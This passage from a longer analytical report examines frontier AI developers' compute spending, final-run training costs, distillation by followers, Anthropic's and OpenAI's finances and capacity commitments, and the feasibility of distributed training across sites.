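| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74 per cent | investor documents and press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50 per cent | reported figures |

Compute shifted from research to customers at OpenAI in 2025, but not at Anthropic over the following year. OpenAI's research share fell from about three quarters to a half within a year, while Anthropic's rose from at least 51 per cent in the first half of 2025 to at least 66 per cent a year later. Their different customers probably explain some of this. OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, whereas Anthropic gets much of its revenue from businesses. MiniMax and Z.ai spent almost all their compute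 budgets on research because they had few sales.

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to more than $8 billion even as research's share of the total fell, because the total grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

No comparable breakdown is known for the other leading developers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips and use them for many other purposes, so outsiders can only estimate the laboratories' share. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for DeepMind at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Its central estimates for the five developers it considers the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) add up to about 6.1 million.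 OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two with a known breakdown, hold a little under half of that.

### Final runs as a share of research compute

The affordability argument is about the cost of the final training run, which the accounts do not list separately. Denain and Wu therefore estimated this cost for released models and compared it with each company's research compute.

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
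|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent | $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent | $27 million |

Companies pay for a model's development months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared each spending period with the models released about a quarter later. They included both pretraining and later training stages, but counted a base model only once if the company also released an adapted version. MiniMax and Z.ai had published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could take the FLOP for most of them from Epoch AI's database and apply the usual cost formula.

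The estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI calculated the cost of that run from the hardware because it had better information on the chips than on the FLOP. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, basing the chip count partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about $390 million, roughly four fifths of the total for all OpenAI's final runs that year. By comparison, GPT-4o would have cost about $40 million at 30 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. If GPT-4.5 was at the low end of all three ranges, final runs would make up about 4 per cent of OpenAI's research compute, and at the high end about 26 per cent. All three values are unlikely to fall at the same end, but the true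 share could easily be a twentieth or a fifth.

Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations for the Chinese companies. In each one, they drew a single utilisation rate and a single price per chip-hour and applied them to every model, because they assumed that both depend mostly on the market and the period. An error in either therefore affects all the models at once instead of averaging out, which makes the intervals wide.

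MiniMax's higher share also depends on an uncertain estimate for its video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent (90 per cent interval: 6.4 to 23.5 per cent). That figure is too low because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also took a third of the research compute, the share for the remaining models would be about 18 per cent.

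The research totals may also be too low, which would make the final-run shares too high. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's research compute at $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, but Epoch AI's tabulation gives $142 million for the last three of those quarters alone. Both figures could be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the first of those four quarters. If the true total for the year is higher, the final-run share is lower than 22.6 per cent. Z.ai's total covers only fees paid to outside suppliers, not its own hardware, so its share of 12.3 per cent may also be too high.

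These figures are all shares of spending. Chips often sit idle during research while researchers fix errors or wait for the next experiment, but developers try to keep them busy throughout a final run. If final runs reach 30 per cent utilisation and experiments 15 per cent, a final run that takes 10 per cent of the money accounts for about 18 per cent of the FLOP. That difference matters for regulators who set thresholds in FLOP, but the affordability argument concerns money.

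Final runs would remain the smaller part of research spending under any of these corrections, so the premise that the cost falls in one indivisible run applies only to a minority of what these companies spent on research. A company can run thousands of experiments at different sites and stop them at any time, though it must still pay for them before it has a product to sell. The share spent on final runs may have fallen further since 2024. If OpenAI divides its planned $50 billion for 2026 as evenly as it divided its 2025 budget, research will get about $25 billion. The run for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly $720 million, would be about 3 per cent of that. OpenAI will have trained other models this year, but even a run three times as expensive would take less than a tenth of the research budget.

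### Inference that the books call research

The accounts classify compute by its purpose, so inference counts as research when it generates RL attempts or training data, or when a company's researchers use a model to write code for their experiments.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (models that write and run software over many steps) had recently been doubling about every month. Epoch AI valued this use at the prices customers pay, which normally include a profit, so the compute probably cost OpenAI less. This growth cannot last long, since doubling every month would mean a roughly 4,000-fold increase in a year.

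Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 shows how much the classification could matter. At most 34 per cent went to serving users, including free ones. Anthropic does not publish how much of the remaining $5.93 billion paid for RL attempts, generated data and the staff's own agents. If the share were 40 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, inference of every kind would come to about $5.4 billion, or 60 per cent of the bill. With any similar share, most of the company's compute spending would count as research when classified by purpose and as inference when classified by type of computation.

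Company accounts do not directly show whether compute has moved from pretraining to RL. Anthropic reports one total for research and development, and OpenAI's investor documents separated training from research but did not break training down by stage.

The difference between purpose and operation also helps explain why forecasts for the whole market look so unlike the developers' accounts. The research firm Gartner expects spending on inference to overtake spending on training in 2026, at $23.3 billion against $19 billion, The New Indian Express reported. Inference would then account for 55 per cent of the total, rising to 59 per cent in 2027. Anthropic, however, does not spend most of its compute money on serving customers.

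Gartner's $42.3 billion total covers a much smaller market than its headline suggests, because it includes only "AI-optimised infrastructure as a service", meaning AI computing that companies rent from cloud providers. OpenAI alone plans to spend more than that in 2026, and Anthropic's planned spending for the first nine months is nearly half of it. The forecast must therefore exclude most of what these two developers spend, perhaps because Gartner does not count large long-term contracts for dedicated capacity. It would also leave out the chips that Google and Meta buy for their own use.

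Many of the remaining companies in Gartner's market adapt existing models and run them in their own products. They do little of the research that frontier developers do, so inference takes a large share of their spending. They also make up much of the demand for chips. Epoch AI calculates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Gartner's forecast is reasonable evidence that the wider economy is using more AI, which may eventually bring the developers more revenue, but it cannot show how a frontier developer divides its costs.

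Spending is also a poor measure of how much work customers get. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, had grown 2.6-fold. Newer chips and systems are better suited to inference. If this benefits a developer's serving more than its training, the serving share of its spending can fall even while the developer answers many more questions.

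### What followers can leave out

If final training runs take only a tenth to a quarter of research compute, a company that already knew which methods worked could in principle get the same result for a fraction of the original cost. A rival that repeated OpenAI's final 2024 runs without the experiments would have saved about 90 per cent of that cost.

In practice nobody can skip all the experiments, but Denain and Wu describe ways to skip some. A follower can learn methods from published papers and rumours, or study a leading model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. Knowing that an approach can work also saves money, because the follower can concentrate on it instead of testing many.

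The most direct way is distillation, training a model on a better one's output, as Microsoft and Nvidia did openly with Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Anthropic says that MiniMax distilled Claude without permission, collecting over 13 million exchanges, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens and Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens, MiniMax would have paid about $2 million, a small sum next to the $141 million it spent on research compute.

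If followers save on experiments in this way, final runs should take up a larger share of research compute at followers than at leaders. Denain and Wu tested this with their three companies. MiniMax fits, with 22.6 per cent against OpenAI's 9.6, but Z.ai, at 12.3 per cent, is hardly different from OpenAI. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's model GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, which is very weak evidence that Z.ai also used distillation. Models can pick up that habit from AI-written text on the web, and Denain and Wu give it little weight. With three companies and such wide error ranges, they consider the evidence inconclusive.

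MiniMax's figure is weaker support than it first appears, because much of the difference from OpenAI's comes from Hailuo, a video model. OpenAI's main expense was a large language model, and experiments on video may follow a different pattern. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share is between 12 and perhaps 18 per cent, and its interval easily includes OpenAI's.

The test may also measure the wrong quantity. A follower that can copy methods might run fewer experiments but also train a smaller final model, which would leave the ratio between the two costs unchanged. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute over a year, about a twenty-third of OpenAI's spending in 2024. If that got it close to the frontier, it had a large cost advantage whatever share went to final runs. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities, scored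 about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That comparison covers one field, and Z.ai's accounts end in mid-2025, so nobody outside the company knows what GLM-5.3 cost to develop.

The low cost of following weakens the affordability argument in one respect, since a company or mid-sized state that cannot pay for the frontier may still stay within a year of it. But it also makes the frontier harder for private investors to fund, because the leader alone pays for the failed experiments. A leader can keep its methods secret and try to detect customers who collect its output in bulk. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation, in which followers train their models on Claude's answers, but followers who buy those answers are also paying customers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that the company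 has not said how much of its revenue comes from them. Anthropic's accounts classify the compute used to produce those answers as serving, even when a rival uses the answers for research.

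## Company accounts: whether customers' payments cover the cost

Anthropic spends at least two thirds of its compute budget on research and internal use, so sales can fund its next models only if customers pay much more than it costs to serve them. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's confidential draft prospectus, put 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion and the operating loss at more than $8 billion. Revenue therefore covered little more than a third of operating costs that year, but it covered 96 per cent in the first half of 2026.

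### Anthropic's sales and costs in 2026

Anthropic's revenue for those six months was $16.29 billion, and its operating loss, the amount by which running costs exceeded revenue, was $693 million. Many headlines gave its net loss of $80.7 billion instead, but Hindustan Times reports that $72.4 billion of that came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares, and similar instruments. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become worth more, and the company has to record the increase as a loss even though it has paid out no money.

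The half-year total also hides a large change between the two quarters. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware, The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Some entries were calculated from these by subtraction or division.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Operating result |
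|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 | no quarterly figure |
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.67 | −$3.1 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 | −$0.6 billion |

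Revenue per compute dollar is a company's total revenue divided by its total compute spending, including research. Above $1, customers' payments cover all of the company's compute, but not necessarily its salaries, sales fees and offices. Anthropic passed $1 around the start of 2026 and made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter.

The $2.08 figure probably makes Anthropic's finances look better than they are. The company books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so around the start of 2025 it ordered much of what it used in spring 2026. Its quarterly revenue grew about thirtyfold between those dates. Demand grew far faster than the supply of chips, which raised revenue per dollar. If Anthropic had foreseen the demand, it would presumably have ordered more chips, and the ratio would have been lower.

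Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, but its compute bill grew by 78 per cent. It spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, more than the whole increase in the bill. If that capacity cost twice as much as long-term capacity would have, then at long-term prices Anthropic would have earned about $2.29 in revenue per dollar of compute, more than in the second quarter. The fall in revenue per dollar of compute may therefore come entirely from the higher price of short-term capacity. The fall may also continue, because Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term.

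The third-quarter loss of $567 million also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's cash flow was stronger than its operating result. TheZvi, a blog that analyzed the prospectus in detail, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Part of that was probably interest on investors' money, since companies normally count interest in their operating cash flow. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in those six months.

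### Applying the self-funding condition

A developer meets the self-funding condition if the money it keeps from selling its current models covers the cost of research for the next ones. Anthropic pays for that research while its current models are on sale, so one can compare the two amounts within the same six months.

Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. That margin is too high for this purpose because it leaves out the fees that cloud marketplaces charge. Anthropic made 48 per cent of its sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the fee under sales, marketing and partnerships. In 2025 the fee was about 16 cents on each dollar of such sales, according to a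 Reuters analysis. After also deducting fees and marketing, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar in the first half of 2026, or about $10.7 billion.

Everything else, mainly research but including administration, cost about $11.4 billion. Anthropic therefore missed the condition by $0.7 billion, which was its operating loss. It met the condition in the second quarter with about $1 billion to spare, but met it in the third only if the donation charge is left out.

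Altman and Amodei's weaker claim, that each model earns back its own research cost, seems to hold for Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic kept $10.7 billion in six months of 2026, more than the $7.3 billion it spent on all compute in 2025, when it presumably did most of the research behind those models. The $7.3 billion excludes researchers' pay but includes compute used to serve customers that year.

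Anthropic's revenue has to keep covering its costs as its spending grows. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company's compute spending is rising about fourfold a year. Its revenue has recently grown at a similar rate. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier. If sales kept growing by that percentage every month, they would increase nearly fivefold in a year.

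If Anthropic's revenue and compute spending each kept growing at the rate they did between the second and third quarters of 2026, its revenue per dollar of compute would fall to about $1.41 in the next quarter, $1.17 in the one after, and below $1 in the third. Its sales would then again be too low to pay for its chips. This projection is pessimistic because short-term prices made the third-quarter compute bill unusually high, but it shows a year's gains being undone in only three quarters.

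### Contracts that fix the cost in advance

If sales disappoint, Anthropic can stop an experiment, but it can't cancel most of the computing capacity it has ordered. Tom's Hardware added up the contracts in the prospectus and got a total of about $782–807 billion.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, leases of Google's chips | about $161.2 billion | five years | no, except on default |
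| Google | at least $114.5 billion | to July 2033 | only if Google breaks the contract |
| Google and others, further chips | $125–150 billion (estimate) | delivery 2028–2031 | not stated; payment depends on delivery |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
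| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda does not secure its site in time |
| AMD | over $20 billion, not fixed | first capacity in 2027 | only if AMD breaks the contract |

The contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $431 billion, more than half the total. Anthropic can leave them only if something goes wrong on the supplier's side or Anthropic itself defaults. The SpaceXAI contract is the easiest to end. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, so cancelling it would save about $37 billion a year. But SpaceXAI can also give notice, and Anthropic would then lose the chips when it might need them.

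In an amended filing in November, Anthropic put its commitments at $895.4 billion. This figure leaves out the further Google chips and the AMD contract because neither has a fixed price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without those two items, Tom's Hardware's sum would be $637 billion. The difference presumably comes from deals the first filing did not describe and contracts Anthropic had since signed or enlarged.

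Many of these contracts are minimum purchase commitments, which oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Its minimum commitments, not counting equipment leases such as Broadcom's, grew from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the tenant leaves after a year, the owner saves only the operating cost, so suppliers want these commitments before they build.

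These promises turn the variable cost of serving customers into a fixed one, because Anthropic has to estimate years ahead how many questions customers will ask and how much research it will want to do. Its position then resembles the one in the affordability argument, except that Anthropic pays as suppliers deliver the capacity and can use each delivery to earn money towards the next. It can also move chips between customers and research, whereas money already spent on a training run can't be redirected.

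Anthropic's commitments for the next year look manageable if its revenue keeps growing. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to The Standard. If fees and marketing continue to take a fifth of revenue, other costs stay at their third-quarter level of roughly $9 billion a year, and Anthropic buys no more short-term capacity, it would need revenue of about $99 billion over those 12 months to break even. That is 22 per cent more than its October run rate of $81 billion, and at October's pace of growth the run rate would reach it around the end of 2026. If growth stopped at $81 billion, Anthropic would lose about $14 billion over the year.

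Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of the commitments before the end of 2030, with the annual cost rising to an average of $116 billion from October 2027. A forecast that is wrong by a year could therefore bankrupt the company. Amodei warned on a podcast that if revenue grew fivefold a year when the company had planned for tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". For example, a company with revenue of 10 might expect 100 next year and order compute for 60. If the forecast is right, it has 40 left for everything else, but if revenue reaches only 50, it cannot pay for the compute.

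Anthropic's revenue could easily fall short, because most customers pay by use. Muppidi and Hirsch point out that five of them brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Khaleej Times reports that Meta, one of the largest customers, has been trying to use Claude less. So far, though, existing customers have been spending far more each year. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* calculates that a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spends about $900.

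Investors bear the risk that this growth stops. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only $9.4 billion of investors' money since its founding. In November it raised another $117.6 billion before fees, three and a half times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. About $91.6 billion came from selling shares to the public and $26.0 billion from a private sale (Anthropic 2026). The private buyers included Google, Broadcom, Microsoft and AMD, all of which Anthropic has promised to pay for chips or computing capacity.

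Revenue now pays for almost all of Anthropic's current work, including research on its next models. It is not yet enough to pay for the computing capacity the company has ordered for later years, and Anthropic has raised a reserve from investors in case sales do not grow enough to cover it.

### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but in June 2026 the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited statement for 2025. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reports revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It states that the *Financial Times* independently verified the documents.

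OpenAI's costs were $19.18 billion for research and development, $7.5 billion in direct costs of revenue, $5.73 billion for sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion for administration. After the direct costs it had $5.57 billion left, a margin of 43 per cent. Sales and marketing cost more than that, so none of the research money came from customers. Sevilla and colleagues believe OpenAI counts compute for free users as marketing, which would explain why that item is so large. Even if marketing had cost nothing, OpenAI would have needed about $45 billion in revenue at that margin to pay for its research.

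About 9 per cent of the revenue came from Microsoft and SoftBank, which both own part of OpenAI, according to capefearadvisors. They may well have wanted the products, but sales to shareholders don't show that outsiders will pay as much.

Comparisons that make OpenAI look much worse than Anthropic in 2026 use figures from different years. In 2025, customers' payments covered 38 per cent of OpenAI's costs and at most 37 per cent of Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) gives OpenAI's 2024 revenue as $3.7 billion, or 30 per cent of its $12.48 billion costs. Both companies therefore depended largely on investors until the end of 2025. Anthropic's customers began to cover its costs within the next few months, but without OpenAI's accounts for 2026, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's have too.

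### What GPT-5 earned back

Company totals mix the revenue of old models with the cost of new ones, so Sevilla and colleagues tried to draw up accounts for one generation of models. They counted everything OpenAI sold in the 127 days between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in 2025. OpenAI's revenue was about $1 billion in July and about $1.7 billion in December, which implies about $6 billion for the period if growth was smooth.

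OpenAI spent about $4 billion running the models, including for free users. That left a gross profit of $2 billion, a margin of about 30 per cent (90 per cent interval 25 to 45). Staff who ran the products cost another $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion and administration $0.2 billion, so OpenAI roughly broke even before research. It also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue, so it probably made a loss even before research.

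Research spending is hard to assign to one model because the same experiments may help several. Sevilla and colleagues counted only what OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, about $5 billion, and considered this estimate conservative. GPT-5 would have had to remain the flagship for ten months to earn that back at a gross profit of $2 billion every four months. The researchers judged that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

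Sevilla and colleagues worked from press reports, before the leaked statement appeared, and assumed that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025. At the leaked figure of $19.18 billion, the four months of research and development would have cost about $6.4 billion, and GPT-5 would have needed nearly 13 months to cover that cost. The leaked total may include items they left out, but it makes their conclusion more likely to be right. They do not think such a loss makes a model a bad investment, because its research also helps later models and its success attracts customers and investors.

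### Who has already paid for the chips

Even when a developer's sales cover its bills, they may not yet cover what its suppliers have spent. A cloud company buys chips and buildings up front and recovers the money from customers over several years. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Operating cash flow is the money a company's businesses bring in after running costs, and for these companies it includes money from advertising, shopping and software. If the projection was right, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at that rate.

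This weakens the claim that revenue now funds the frontier. It does not show that AI is unprofitable, because any business that builds quickly spends before it earns, and the capital spending also includes warehouses and data centres for other uses. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid enough to cover the agreed rent on the chips it used. The chips' owners will get their money back only if Anthropic and other tenants can keep paying for years.

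### How dependence on sales affects the pace

A developer that relies on sales has a strong reason to release new models early. Anthropic made more than 80 per cent of its revenue in a recent quarter from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Its customers move quickly to newer models, and if Anthropic has none to offer, they can move to a competitor's. In the year to September 2027, Anthropic will owe about $5.8 billion a month for capacity, whether or not it releases a new model.

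Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company also disclosed delaying the pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic said such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability might outpace safety.

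According to Semafor, Anthropic's earlier rules required it to stop training a model that had crossed a set threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. The company dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, and committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic reasoned in the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

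Neither statement mentions money, and no public evidence shows that a need for revenue caused the change. Anthropic was making large losses at the time. If those losses had kept it from slowing down, one might expect it to be more willing to do so after its first profit. But by TheZvi's reading of the October prospectus, it still will not slow down unless the whole industry does. It has accepted some limits of its own, though, and The Standard reports that it was considering a rule requiring people to review decisions in some of its research and development.

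A profitable company can probably pause more easily than one that loses money. A company that depends on new investment has to keep persuading investors, who mostly want the next model. OpenAI lost about $1.7 billion a month in 2025 and could not have paused for long without asking investors for more money. Anthropic had about $132 billion at the end of September 2026 and raised another $117.6 billion in November. Together, these would cover the $69.8 billion due over the following year without any sales. Its co-founders will also hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders could not easily force it to hurry.

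A pause in training might increase Anthropic's income for a while, because its customers want more compute than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent serving paying customers brought in about $6.80. If it had moved a tenth of its research compute to customers and earned a third as much per dollar from it, revenue would have risen by about $1.3 billion, enough to turn its operating loss into a profit. Developers' pauses so far have been brief, such as Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run. Anthropic's revenue rose in every quarter of 2026 for which it has published results.

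A cash reserve does not solve the problem Kaplan described, however, because it does not keep customers, even if it covers payments to suppliers. If Anthropic alone paused for six months, it would be left with only older models, the kind that brought in less than a fifth of its revenue in that recent quarter.

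## Observed data centres and distributed training: whether the work still needs one giant site

The affordability argument depends on most of a frontier model's cost falling in one run that a developer cannot divide. Developers can divide their work in three ways, and people call all three "distributed". They can train a model in stages and sell the early versions. They can split the work into many separate jobs, such as experiments, RL attempts and customers' questions, and stop any of them. Or they can use chips in several cities to work on the same model.

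Work can be divided over time, over jobs or over places, and each can happen without the others. A thousand small experiments may share one building, while a single pretraining run may be spread across two cities and still cost its developer the full amount. Dividing work over time or jobs affects when the developer has to pay, while dividing it over places mainly affects where the developer finds electricity and chips, and who owns them.

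Developers can spread RL over time because it can continue after a model's release. Patel and AJ (2025) point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that DeepSeek improved R1 this way, by running more RL on the published model and then updating it. Whether developers can also spread the work across sites depends on how much data the chips have to exchange.

### Why pretraining ties chips together

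Pretraining repeats one cycle hundreds of thousands of times:

1. The developer puts a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and gives every group a different part of a batch of text.
2. Each group predicts the text and works out how every parameter should change.
3. The groups send one another their proposed changes and average them.
4. Every group applies the same average, so that all the copies stay identical, and the next batch begins.

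The third step causes the difficulty, because the proposed changes take up as much space as the model and no group can continue until it has the average. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, and its pretraining took about 235,000 cycles. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange would take about eight days over a typical home connection, so the whole run would take some 5,000 years. The chips inside each group need even faster links, because a model of this size does not fit on one chip and they must pass intermediate results back and forth within every cycle.

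Waiting for every group also wastes more time as a cluster grows, because failures become more frequent. A Google DeepMind team simulated this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). If each chip fails about once a year, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and one of 2.4 million has a failure every 13 seconds. In the simulation, a single synchronised run on 2.4 million chips did useful work only 40 per cent of the time, even though it could drop broken chips and carry on. When the team divided the chips into 16 groups that did not wait for one another, the figure rose to 86 per cent. The team chose the chip counts arbitrarily, and its real experiments used only thousands of chips, but the result suggests that very large runs may need this kind of division even inside one site.

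### Why RL and serving are looser

The machines that write RL attempts do not need to exchange anything with one another. They send the attempts to a central cluster, which adjusts the model's parameters and sends the new version back to them. Only the central cluster needs the tight connections that pretraining requires.

Prime Intellect, a company that builds networks for distributed training, tested this with volunteers' machines around the world. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company continued RL on a model with 32 billion parameters. The volunteers produced 4,096 attempts in each round. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, at four bytes per token, a round's attempts took up about 160 megabytes. The updated parameters sent back to the volunteers took up 62 gigabytes and needed 14 minutes to reach everyone.

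Those 14 minutes barely slowed training, because the volunteers kept generating attempts with parameters up to two rounds old while the central cluster spent about 22 minutes on each round. A correct solution from a slightly outdated model is still useful for training. Jaghouar and colleagues think delays of four or five rounds might also work, but had not tested them.

In INTELLECT-2, the volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster, so roughly 80 per cent of the compute could have been anywhere. The share would be lower for a whole frontier training run, which includes pretraining. If a developer split a run's FLOP equally between pretraining and RL, and split the RL as in INTELLECT-2, about 41 per cent of the run could be spread widely and the rest would still need closely connected chips.

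Serving customers depends even less on a single giant site. A serving site needs to receive each new model's parameters only once, and it can produce each answer independently of the others. Even a large model needs only a modest group of connected chips to write an answer, so a developer can place these groups wherever it finds power. The same groups can also generate attempts for RL. Patel and AJ report that at least one laboratory uses idle serving chips to produce training data. Because a developer must have enough chips for its busiest hours, using the spare ones for training at other times adds almost no cost.

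### Pretraining over long distances

Developers can pretrain a model across distant sites if the connection is fast enough or the sites exchange results less often. Large companies can afford the fast connection. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes their runs across several data centres from community projects that train models over the internet, and the two have very different prospects.

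Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt pretraining run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States and connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each batch would be so large that the chips would take about five seconds to process it. A signal would cross the network in 24 milliseconds, and with enough fibre the sites could exchange data in under a quarter of a second. The run would therefore take at most 5 per cent longer than on a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

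This calculation assumes that engineers have already solved how to coordinate chips within each site, and nobody has tried such a run. Real examples are much smaller in extent. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI says that training clusters made of several linked campuses remain uncommon and that companies have demonstrated them only below frontier scale.

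Developers with slow connections use DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches and then sends only the total change. Sites can train for up to 500 batches between exchanges, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse. But quality drops as more sites join. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single site for the same result.

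Google's researchers have also tested the version of DiLoCo in which groups do not wait for one another. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest training run over the internet with published results. Anyone with eight suitable chips could join. Participants trained for 20 minutes, compressed their changes to the model more than 146-fold, and exchanged them in about 70 seconds.

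| Run | Work | Parameters | Participants | Time lost to communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | pretraining | 10 billion | up to 14 machines with eight chips each | about 18 per cent |
| Covenant-72B | pretraining | 72 billion | up to 20 at once, with at least eight chips each | about 5.5 per cent |
| INTELLECT-2 | RL | 32 billion | one central cluster and more than 800 other machines | almost none |

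Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, but Meta had trained Llama 2 on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so performing comparably to it is a modest result.

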